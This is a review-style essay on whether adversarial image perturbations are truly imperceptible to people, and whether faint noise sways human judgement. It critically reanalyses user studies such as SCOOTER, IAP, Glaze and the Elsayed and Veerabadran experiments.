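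A pixel limit works best as a way to rule out visible changes. If the limit is below the threshold for the most visible pattern under given viewing conditions, every change within it should be invisible under those conditions. Such a limit also rules out many larger changes that people wouldn't notice, such as the small box on the cat. A limit of 8 levels is too high for this purpose, since people noticed gradient-sign noise on the panda at 4 levels.

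## Noise and edits designed to escape notice

Some attacks change a picture more than ordinary attacks do, but in places, colours or forms that people are meant to overlook. The evidence that people do overlook these changes ranges from distance formulas to a study with 346 participants.

### Noise in busy regions

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, use masking, which hides noise in the more varied parts of a photograph. They found that the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient step many times, left recognisable patterns in plain areas. Their version measures how much the grey levels vary around each pixel and leaves the plain areas unchanged. Because the attack then has fewer pixels to work on, it has to change each of them more. Zhang and colleagues' smooth attack likewise keeps sharp changes out of smooth areas.

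Göpfert and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on 35 people. They took 80 ImageNet photographs, four from each of 20 classes, and made three side-by-side pairs from each: the original with itself, with an ordinary-noise version, and with a hidden-noise version. Each participant saw all 240 pairs in random order, for five seconds each, and had unlimited time to answer "identical" or "different".

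Moving the noise into busy regions clearly made it harder to see. On average, people called more than half of the hidden-noise pairs identical, but fewer than half of the ordinary-noise pairs. The difference was very large, at about 2.3 standard deviations, though Göpfert and colleagues give the exact percentages only in a chart. People almost always recognised identical pairs as identical.

People could still sometimes see the hidden noise. The abstract describes it as "imperceptible even to an astute observer", and the results section concludes that people did not perceive the altered images as different from the originals. One of the study's own tests contradicts this, because people called hidden-noise pairs identical less often than pairs that really were identical. The rank-based version of that test gives a p-value of 1.28 × 10⁻⁷, about the smallest possible for 35 people, so all or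 nearly all of them must have shown this difference. Since they rarely called identical pairs different, most of their "different" answers for hidden-noise pairs must have come from changes they could see. The phrase "barely perceptible", which Göpfert and colleagues use in their discussion, fits the data better.

The test was strict because people saw the original beside the altered image and saw each photograph in several pairs. The noise was also strong, since Göpfert and colleagues required the classifier to be 99% certain of a chosen wrong label and set the noise limit too high to have any practical effect. Hidden noise with a limit of 8 levels might therefore escape notice more often than the noise in these images did. The researchers also note that some faint traces remained, particularly along strong edges.

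### Changes measured by perceived colour

Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large to people. In *Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) therefore minimise perceived colour difference instead of a pixel norm. They measure it with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. By a rule of thumb given in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people can't see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

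Zhao, Liu and Larson based their attack on Carlini and Wagner's and compared the two in their most thorough search. The new attack's noise had a larger 2-norm (0.56 versus 0.41) and a larger maximum pixel change (6.58 versus 3.74, apparently in levels), but a smaller total colour difference (33 versus 54).

These figures were calculated with formulas rather than collected from viewers. A survey of the field, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), nevertheless treats the work as a demonstration that larger perturbations can remain imperceptible. An attack that minimises a particular measure should score well on it, so the lower colour difference shows that the search worked, but a viewing test is needed to find out whether people see less noise.

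The figures may not separate visible noise from invisible noise. If the total is the root of the summed squared colour differences and the images are 299 pixels wide and high, dividing the total by 299 gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel. This is 0.11 for the new attack and 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's. An ordinary iterative attack in the same comparison has a total of 256, or 0.86 per pixel. By the rule of thumb, a typical pixel would look unchanged under all three attacks. Individual pixels could still exceed 1, especially when an attack concentrates its changes in a few places.

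CIEDE2000 also compares images one pixel at a time, so it gives the same score to fine speckle and broad blotches if the colours differ equally, although people see blotches much more easily at a normal viewing distance. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) deals with part of this problem by combining a perceived colour distance with a rule that protects smooth regions. It claims that this makes the altered image harder for people to tell from the original, but the two measures alone can't establish what people see.

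### Patches that blend in

An adversarial patch changes only one part of an image, usually with no limit on how much the pixels there can change. Early patches looked like bright stickers. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) presents an "invisible adversarial patch" that relies on detailed texture to hide changes, and on people being less sensitive to changes in brightness and saturation than to changes in the basic colour.

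The second property is debatable, because people see fine patterns better in brightness than in colour. But keeping the basic colour does prevent coloured speckle, which is easy to see when the pattern is coarse. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their method with a common one that changes red, green and blue separately, the patches scored much worse on automatic measures of similarity.

The viewing test had 28 participants with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of one clean and one altered image. Ten of the altered images had an IAP patch, and ten had a patch made with an older method that limits changes to 16 levels. In the paper's main experiments, a patch covers 14% of the image. Participants could label the left image, the right image, both or neither as adversarial. They picked out 4.2% of the IAP patches and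 94.5% of those made with the older method.

The comparison is convincing because the same people chose from the same four answers for both kinds of patch, so a general reluctance to choose an image can't explain the 90-point gap. The high rate for the older patches also shows that 16-level noise can be easy to see when it fills a square beside a clean copy. In the M-Attack-V2 test, people who saw one image at a time identified only 42% of the images with the same noise limit.

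The 4.2% is much harder to interpret on its own. Every pair contained an altered image, as in the test with altered face photographs, so honest observers who saw no difference would answer "both look clean" and score 0%. A score of 4.2% is therefore not "below chance", and it doesn't mean that people could see the patch in only 4.2% of the pairs.

If all 28 participants answered every question, 4.2% is about 12 correct answers out of 280. Whether that beats guessing depends on how often people picked the wrong image, which Dutta and Zhang don't state in their text. Twelve wrong picks would fit guessing. If there was only one, the formula for three answers gives a d′ of about 0.7, and people forced to choose an image would have been right nearly 70% of the time. This calculation treats "both look adversarial" as another undecided answer. Dutta and Zhang say that a few people chose it for IAP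 pairs and attribute this to growing suspicion. Those people may have noticed something in the altered image, but their answers still count as failures to detect it.

The older patches may also have affected the answers about the new ones. People who have just seen several obvious squares may expect every patch to look like that and call an image with a faint patch clean. Showing only the IAP pairs to a separate group would check for this effect. The test shows that IAP patches are far less visible than the older ones, but not that they are invisible.

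### How SCOOTER tests unrestricted attacks

An unrestricted attack changes a picture's colours, textures or content without limiting how much the pixels change. The claim is that people who see the altered picture without the original don't notice the changes.

Fazlija and colleagues used SCOOTER, their framework for viewing tests, to check this claim for six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps. The 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half for altered images and half for unaltered ones.

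The unaltered images came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the classifier identified correctly with high confidence and that showed only one kind of object from the ImageNet list. They also removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, coloured frames, filters or other visible editing, because participants could reasonably have called those altered.

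Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They had to use a desktop or laptop computer, turn the screen to full brightness and switch off filters such as night mode. Before the main task, they had to pass two checks:

- *Colour vision*: they had to answer correctly for all five test images, four with a hidden digit and one without.
- *Understanding*: after reading examples of recolouring, noise, filters and unusually sharp edges, they had to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made these images by hand, so that people didn't learn what a particular attack looks like.

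Each person then rated 50 unaltered photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. The ratings ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". The study excluded anyone who failed two or more attention checks.

Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 produced usable ratings. Of the rest, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the test of understanding, five failed the attention checks, and 16 withdrew or had technical problems. Many who failed the colour test had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so some may have been careless rather than colour-blind.

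Strict exclusions seem to have made little difference to the ratings here, although they can leave an unusually observant group. In one experiment, Fazlija and colleagues let seven people who had found only four of the six altered images continue to the main task. Including them moved the average rating of altered images from −1.67 to −1.65. Stricter rules about speed and repeated answers also changed the averages very little.

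### The ratings for each attack

None of the six attacks came close to meeting SCOOTER's limit of a 0.2-point gap between the average ratings of unaltered and altered images. In this table, the gap is the unaltered average minus the altered average.

| Attack | What it changes | Altered images | Unaltered images | Gap | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colours of the whole image | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
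| cAdv | Colours of chosen regions | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of each region, from a library of realistic ones | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | Content, with a diffusion model | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| AdvPP | Content, with a diffusion model | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | Content, with a diffusion model | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8% |

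AdvPP would fail the equivalence test even if the tolerance were a full point instead of 0.2, because the smallest gap is 1.11 points. The p-values for the upper limit are 1.000, so the data are strong evidence that the true gaps exceed 0.2. This is more than a failed equivalence test normally shows, which is only that equivalence remains unproven.

Fazlija and colleagues describe the visible signs that the images had been altered. Natural Color Fool often produced strong, unrealistic colours across the whole picture, and cAdv added patches of colour. DiffAttack left some surfaces too smooth and damaged text in the images. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and distorted backgrounds. ACA produced almost entirely new pictures, with an abstract main object and little background detail.

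The unaltered photographs also received lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, although they came from the same set as in the other experiments. People spent more than 8 seconds on each image in those two experiments, compared with about 6 to 6.6 seconds in the others. Altered images that were harder to spot probably made people suspicious of the unaltered ones too. The rating of altered images alone can therefore mislead. SemanticAdv did slightly better than ACA on that rating, but ACA had a slightly smaller gap between the ratings of unaltered and altered images.

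The participants knew that some images were altered, had studied examples and could earn a place on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past a single picture would notice less. But the study shows that people who look for alterations can tell these images from ordinary photographs, so the changes are not imperceptible.

The choice of classifier may have made the attacks look worse than they did in their original papers. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to withstand changes of up to 4 levels, and they acknowledge that fooling such a network may require more conspicuous edits. They checked whether images that also fooled ordinary networks received different ratings, and found almost no relation. But every image came from an attack on the hardened network, so the check doesn't settle whether an attack aimed at an ordinary classifier could succeed with a subtler edit. Testing that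 would require new images and new ratings.

### Attack success and visibility

The more successful attacks tended to be more visible, which suggests a trade-off between fooling the classifier and escaping notice. The attack that people spotted most easily fooled the classifier most often, and the one with the smallest gap in ratings fooled it least often. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success and the gap in ratings is 0.71. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attack's success doesn't correlate with how imperceptible its changes are.

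A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, builds its images without access to the classifier under attack and is designed to keep the changes as small as possible. Its altered images averaged −0.52 and the unaltered ones 0.49, a gap of 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's but still far above the tolerance. It fooled the hardened classifier with 108 of 2,966 images, or 3.6%. With this attack included, the correlation between success and visibility rises to 0.82, though seven attacks are too few to establish a general rule.

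The ratings also cover different sets of photographs, because people rated only images that had fooled the classifier. There were about 240 of these for AdvPP and more than 1,800 for Natural Color Fool. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs that needed little change. Comparing the attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would remove this difference, but the set would be small.

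Automatic quality scores could not replace these ratings. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such scores into one ranking, and Natural Color Fool came first, although people found it the easiest to spot. Several of the scores compare the altered images as a group with the originals as a group, so a set can score well even if each picture contains an implausibly red wall.

### GPT-4o as a first screen

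A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried a cheaper first step. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, instructions based on those for human participants and asked it to rate images one at a time on the same scale. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90.

| Images | Average rating by people | Average rating by GPT-4o | Rated on the correct side by GPT-4o |
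|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o worked well for the four attacks whose changes were fairly obvious. For AdvPP, it gave a negative rating to only 29.5% of the altered images, and its average was on the "real" side of the scale while the human average was on the "modified" side. People may therefore see changes that GPT-4o misses. But if GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, a human study will probably find the changes visible too, so the researcher can improve the attack or drop the claim that people can't see the changes before paying for a study.

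GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may agree more closely with people. Anyone using one would first need to check it against the published human ratings, concentrating on subtle attacks such as AdvPP, because even GPT-4o handles the obvious ones.

### Acceptable noise on artists' work

People also add adversarial noise to their own pictures for protection. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. The tool alters a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style, such as Van Gogh's. To keep the picture looking the same, the tool limits the LPIPS distance from the original, to 0.05 in the main experiments.

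Preventing an image generator from copying a style takes more noise than fooling a classifier. According to *Glaze*, a face recognition network keeps mainly the information that identifies a person, while an image generator has to keep enough to rebuild the whole picture. The image therefore has to change more to shift the generator's internal description of it by the same amount. Older protection tools designed for faces worked poorly against style copying even when the noise was highly visible. The Glaze developers reduced the problem by concentrating the changes on features related to style.

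In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% said they would like to use the tool. With so many participants, chance would move the 92% by less than two percentage points, so it is a good estimate of the share of similar artists who accept the changes.

The 92% figure measures how many artists accepted the noise, not how many failed to see it. It would include artists who saw no difference as well as any who noticed a faint texture in the sky but found it acceptable in exchange for protection. In theory, all of the artists could have seen the noise. The three-point scale in Shah and colleagues' pose study would have separated those who saw it from those who didn't.

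Whether people accept visible noise also depends on its purpose. Over 93% of the artists surveyed believed that Glaze effectively protects an artist's style, which gave them a reason to tolerate a visible change. The same texture might be unacceptable if it came from a faulty scanner.

Acceptability is arguably the right thing to measure for a tool like Glaze, since artists choose whether to publish the altered picture and don't need to deceive anyone. But *Glaze* also describes its changes as "unnoticeable to human eye". The survey doesn't support that claim, and neither does the LPIPS limit, because no single LPIPS value guarantees invisibility. The noise is probably easier to see in digital illustrations with large areas of flat colour than in paintings with heavy brushwork.

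## Whether faint noise sways people's judgement

People can name an object correctly under plainly visible noise, but noise that nobody could point out might still make them slightly more likely to give one answer than another. A few experiments have tested whether noise that pushes a network towards a wrong label also makes people more likely to choose that label.

### Noise built to transfer to people

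An attacker can't calculate a gradient for a human brain, but noise made for one network often fools others, especially if the attacker computes it for many networks at once. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used this to make noise that might also fool people. They computed the noise for ten networks together and added a layer to each that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre. This kept the noise from relying on detail that people can't see.

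The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. The noise pushed each photograph towards the other category in its pair, changing pixel values by at most 32 levels. The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen in a dimly lit room. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then ten high-contrast random patterns replaced it in quick succession. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The exposures were so short that people made mistakes even on clean photographs, which made small changes in accuracy easier to measure.

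Any strong noise can make a photograph harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues included two controls:

- *Flipped noise*: they turned the noise upside down before adding it. Its strength and texture stayed the same, but it no longer lined up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.
- *No correct answer*: they showed a photograph from neither category, such as an aeroplane, with noise pushing it towards "cat" or "dog". The limit here was 40 levels. Both possible answers were wrong, so damage to the picture gave people no reason to prefer the one that the noise targeted.

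When no correct answer was available, people chose the targeted category more than half the time in all three pairs. When the correct answer was available, most people did worse with the aligned noise than with clean photographs or flipped noise.

| Categories | People tested | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with flipped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
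| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect on people was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Aligned noise raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with flipped noise. The attacks succeeded on the two test networks 57% to 89% of the time.

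### Noise that people could see

Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the noise in the 2018 experiment strong enough for people to notice, so the experiment doesn't test imperceptible noise. On mid-grey, stripes of ±32 levels have a contrast of 50%. The photographs were 14.2 degrees across, which is about 18 pixels per degree at the 256-pixel width that Veerabadran and colleagues give. Even single-pixel stripes would therefore have a frequency of only 9 cycles per degree, where the threshold for seeing steady stripes is below 1% contrast. A brief flash makes stripes harder to see, but the noise was far above the steady-stripe threshold.

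Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people only when viewing time is limited. A later check by Veerabadran and colleagues makes this less clear. They gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and participants misclassified 13.5% of the images with aligned noise, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. This 4.6-point difference is within the range found for brief exposures.

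Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may arise because strong noise can cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Flipping the noise doesn't rule this out, because flipped noise covers different details. The aeroplane photographs are better evidence that the noise sways people's judgement, since they contain no cat or dog to hide. But noise of 40 levels may have contained dog-like features that people could plainly see.

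Elsayed and colleagues also show a photograph in which noise of only 8 levels makes a cat look more like a dog. This illustration suggests that weaker noise might have some influence, but they chose the photograph because the cat already resembled a dog, and they didn't use it in the experiment.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants to test whether people can work out which wrong label a machine has given an image. In most of the experiments, people saw an image that had fooled a network and chose the label they thought it had been given. They did better than chance in every experiment, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to a machine's mistakes than researchers had assumed.

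None of their image sets contained faint noise spread over a photograph. The averages in this table come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images | Choice | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 computer-generated patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
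| The same patterns | All 48 labels, in two versions of the experiment | 10% | 2% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image matches a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 handwritten digits with altered pixels | Nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73% | 50% |
| 106 computer-rendered objects with altered textures | Machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

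The generated patterns and the static are plainly strange images that were not made by altering photographs. The digits were ordinary images with up to 14% of their pixels changed, often in conspicuous places. Only one experiment used photographs, and its noise was a visible patch. Zhou and Firestone mention that such patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the object the machine reports.

Zhou and Firestone chose visible noise because it is more likely to survive a change of angle or size, and so to work in the real world. They doubt that people could see a gibbon in the famous panda photograph, even if they had to choose between two labels. They think this failure might reflect the limits of eyesight rather than a difference in how people and machines recognise objects. Their results show that people can sometimes interpret visible patterns as a machine does, but provide no evidence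 about imperceptible noise.

### How much people agreed with the machine

Even for visible patterns, people agreed with the machine less than it appears from the original figures. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, this share was 88% in one version of the experiment and 90% in the other. Guessing would produce an average of one match in 48 images, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing by this measure. None of the 335 people in the two versions matched the machine on at least half of the images.

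Saunders (2019), in *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, counted people only if their own score was statistically above chance. For the television static, this cut the share of people counted from 81% to 8.4%. The measure is too harsh, because each person made only eight choices and needed at least five matches to count. Someone whose true rate of agreement with the machine was 29%, the average in that experiment, would reach five matches only about one time in twenty. Average agreement is a fairer measure than either count.

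Saunders's analysis of the individual answers is more damaging. In the digit experiment, people tended to answer "8" whatever the machine's answer was. They still chose the machine's answer more often than chance because they rarely chose the other digits. Saunders also found that some of the corner patches contained small pictures that looked just like the object in the machine's label, such as a milk jug, which people could recognise without any insight into machine vision.

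Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each. In one, they changed only the wrong answers people could choose from. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people had to choose between "volcano" and three other labels. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of such images. With alternatives that also fitted the image's colours or shapes, such as "table lamp" and "lighter", agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

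Another experiment used a gradient attack to turn random pixels into static-like images that a network classified with over 99% confidence. People who had to pick which of three images matched a label did no better than chance. These experiments suggest that people mostly used simple features to rule out unlikely labels. They also show that forced choices depend strongly on the alternatives offered, which matters for any test of faint noise.

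### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested noise at strengths common in attack papers. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both images stayed on the screen until the person answered. Because both showed the same object, the object gave no reason to choose either one, so even a weak influence of the noise could affect the answer.

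The noise limits were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants took the test online and each answered 96 test questions, plus eight attention checks with an obvious answer. The experiment had three main versions:

| Photograph | The two altered versions | People | Chose the targeted version (95% interval, all limits together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, such as a cat | One made more cat-like for the networks, one made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% |
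| Something else | Noise towards "cat", and the same noise mirrored left to right | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Something else | Noise towards "cat", and noise towards another category, such as "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% |

In all three versions, people chose the targeted image more often as the noise became stronger. Veerabadran and colleagues report that in the version with two targets, people chose the targeted image 52% of the time at the weakest noise, 2 levels. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the noise chose it 85.3% of the time.

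Choices at 2 levels were also reliably above chance in the other two versions. Relative to the variation between people, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations with photographs of the target, 0.20 with mirrored noise and 0.18 with two targets. Two levels was the weakest noise in the experiment, so the results don't show whether noise of 1 level would also have an effect.

Participants used their own computers, so the images took up different amounts of their visual field. To allow for this, Veerabadran and colleagues computed noise that would still affect the networks after random rotation, shifting and shrinking. Noise that still works after shrinking can't depend only on the finest detail, so their noise may have been coarser, and easier to see, than ordinary noise with the same limit.

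### Ruling out damage to the picture

If noise sharpens a photograph of a cat, people may call that version more cat-like because the cat is clearer, even if the noise itself conveys nothing about cats. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their results for photographs that already show the target.

Mirrored noise has the same strength and texture as the original noise, but it lines up differently with the edges in the photograph. In a separate experiment, people found images with the original noise more distorted than images with mirrored noise. Veerabadran and colleagues report that this distortion didn't explain which images people had called more cat-like.

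The version with two targets is the best control because people saw the same kind of image pair throughout, but chose the more cat-like image in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Suppose someone always picks the cleaner image, and the cleaner image is the one with cat noise in 70% of the pairs. This person would score 70% on the cat questions and 30% on the truck questions, which averages 50%. To score above 50% overall, people have to change their choices with the question.

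The weakness of this version is that people had to answer strange questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. But people who found the question meaningless and guessed would have pulled the result towards 50%, so confusion can't explain a rate above chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign that a few unusual images had produced the result, or that the effect was stronger where the noise was more conspicuous. The second check is weak because they measured conspicuousness with a version of SSIM, which is a poor guide to what people see.

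### How far 52% is from chance

At 2 levels, the effect with two targets is statistically solid but very small. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 51% to 53%. If the noise determined the answer in some trials and people guessed in the rest, it determined the answer in 4% of trials. A rate of 52% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.07.

Such a small effect is easy to miss. An experiment needs about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 52%. If the 96 questions were divided equally among the four limits, the 389 participants made about 9,300 choices at the 2-level limit. A test with 780 judgements per limit, like the one in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a 52% rate.

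The same result would pass an equivalence test with limits of 45% and 55%. The noise does influence the choice, but too little to matter by that standard.

### What the choices say about noticing and naming

People's choices followed the direction of the noise, so their visual systems must have registered some of it. For at least some people and some pairs, the two images weren't strictly indistinguishable. People might still not notice the noise if they saw one of the images on its own. A forced choice can pick up an impression too weak for the person to report, and averaging thousands of choices separates its effect from guesswork.

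Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. This means that people found the question hard, not that the images looked the same to them. A person might see that the sky is grainier in one photograph and still have no idea which is more cat-like. This probably happened often at 8 and 16 levels, since people in other tests could see some of the noise at those limits.

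At 2 levels, it is more plausible that the noise influenced people without their noticing it. People usually missed noise that weak in the bird survey and in the test by Laidlaw and colleagues. But those tests used different attacks, and participants in neither one could view the images side by side for as long as they liked.

A better test would ask the same people, about the same images, whether the two versions look different and which one is more cat-like. If the noise still swayed their choices in pairs where they couldn't detect a difference, that would be much stronger evidence that it influences people without their noticing. Because the effect is small, the second question would need several thousand answers.

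The choices also don't show that people would misname the object. An omelette with noise towards "cat" still looks like an omelette, and participants didn't have to say otherwise. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, participants made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels. The noise slightly sways people's choice between two nearly identical omelettes, but it is far too weak to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like an omelette.

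Both research papers suggest that someone could use such noise to influence people, for example by making a politician look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that even a weak effect on each person could matter across a large population. Neither experiment tested this. Participants had to compare two versions of a picture and answer a specific question about them, whereas someone reading the news sees only one version and can use everything else in it to form an impression.

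### Which noise influences people most

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that their layer imitating the eye was important, but in 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong gain from adding such a layer. They found a clearer difference between noise from convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and noise from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

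In one experiment, 396 people compared two versions of a photograph, one with noise from each type of network. Both versions had noise towards the same category, with a limit of 16 levels. People clearly tended to choose the self-attention version as more like the target category. Its noise contained more edges, and people were somewhat more likely to choose a version whose noise had stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). Noise with the same limit can therefore differ in its influence on people as well as in its visibility.

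### Later experiments

Later studies have produced larger effects, but with stronger changes or with images that contain no original photograph. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to withstand adversarial noise. Changes guided by these networks strongly altered which category people reported, while random noise of the same size did not. The changes were limited to a 2-norm of 30. For images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that would be a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels, far more than the faint noise in the omelette pairs.

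*L-WISE* (2024) changed photographs so that a similar network became more confident of the correct label, and people then found them easier to categorise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits that were ambiguous to networks and asked people which number they saw. After exclusions, 116,715 answers from 246 people remained. Since the digits were generated, the answers show how people interpret ambiguous images, but not whether faint noise on a clear image affects them.

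*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a pilot test in which noise with an ε of 5 was below the level people could detect. The study then used this noise and a collection of brain scans to examine models of the brain's responses to faces, bodies and scenes. It describes the effect of such noise on the brain as unknown.

None of these four studies repeats the test in which people chose between two photographs with noise of 2 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues have published their participants' answers, so other researchers can check the analysis. A new experiment with different photographs and networks would better test whether the two-point effect holds more generally.
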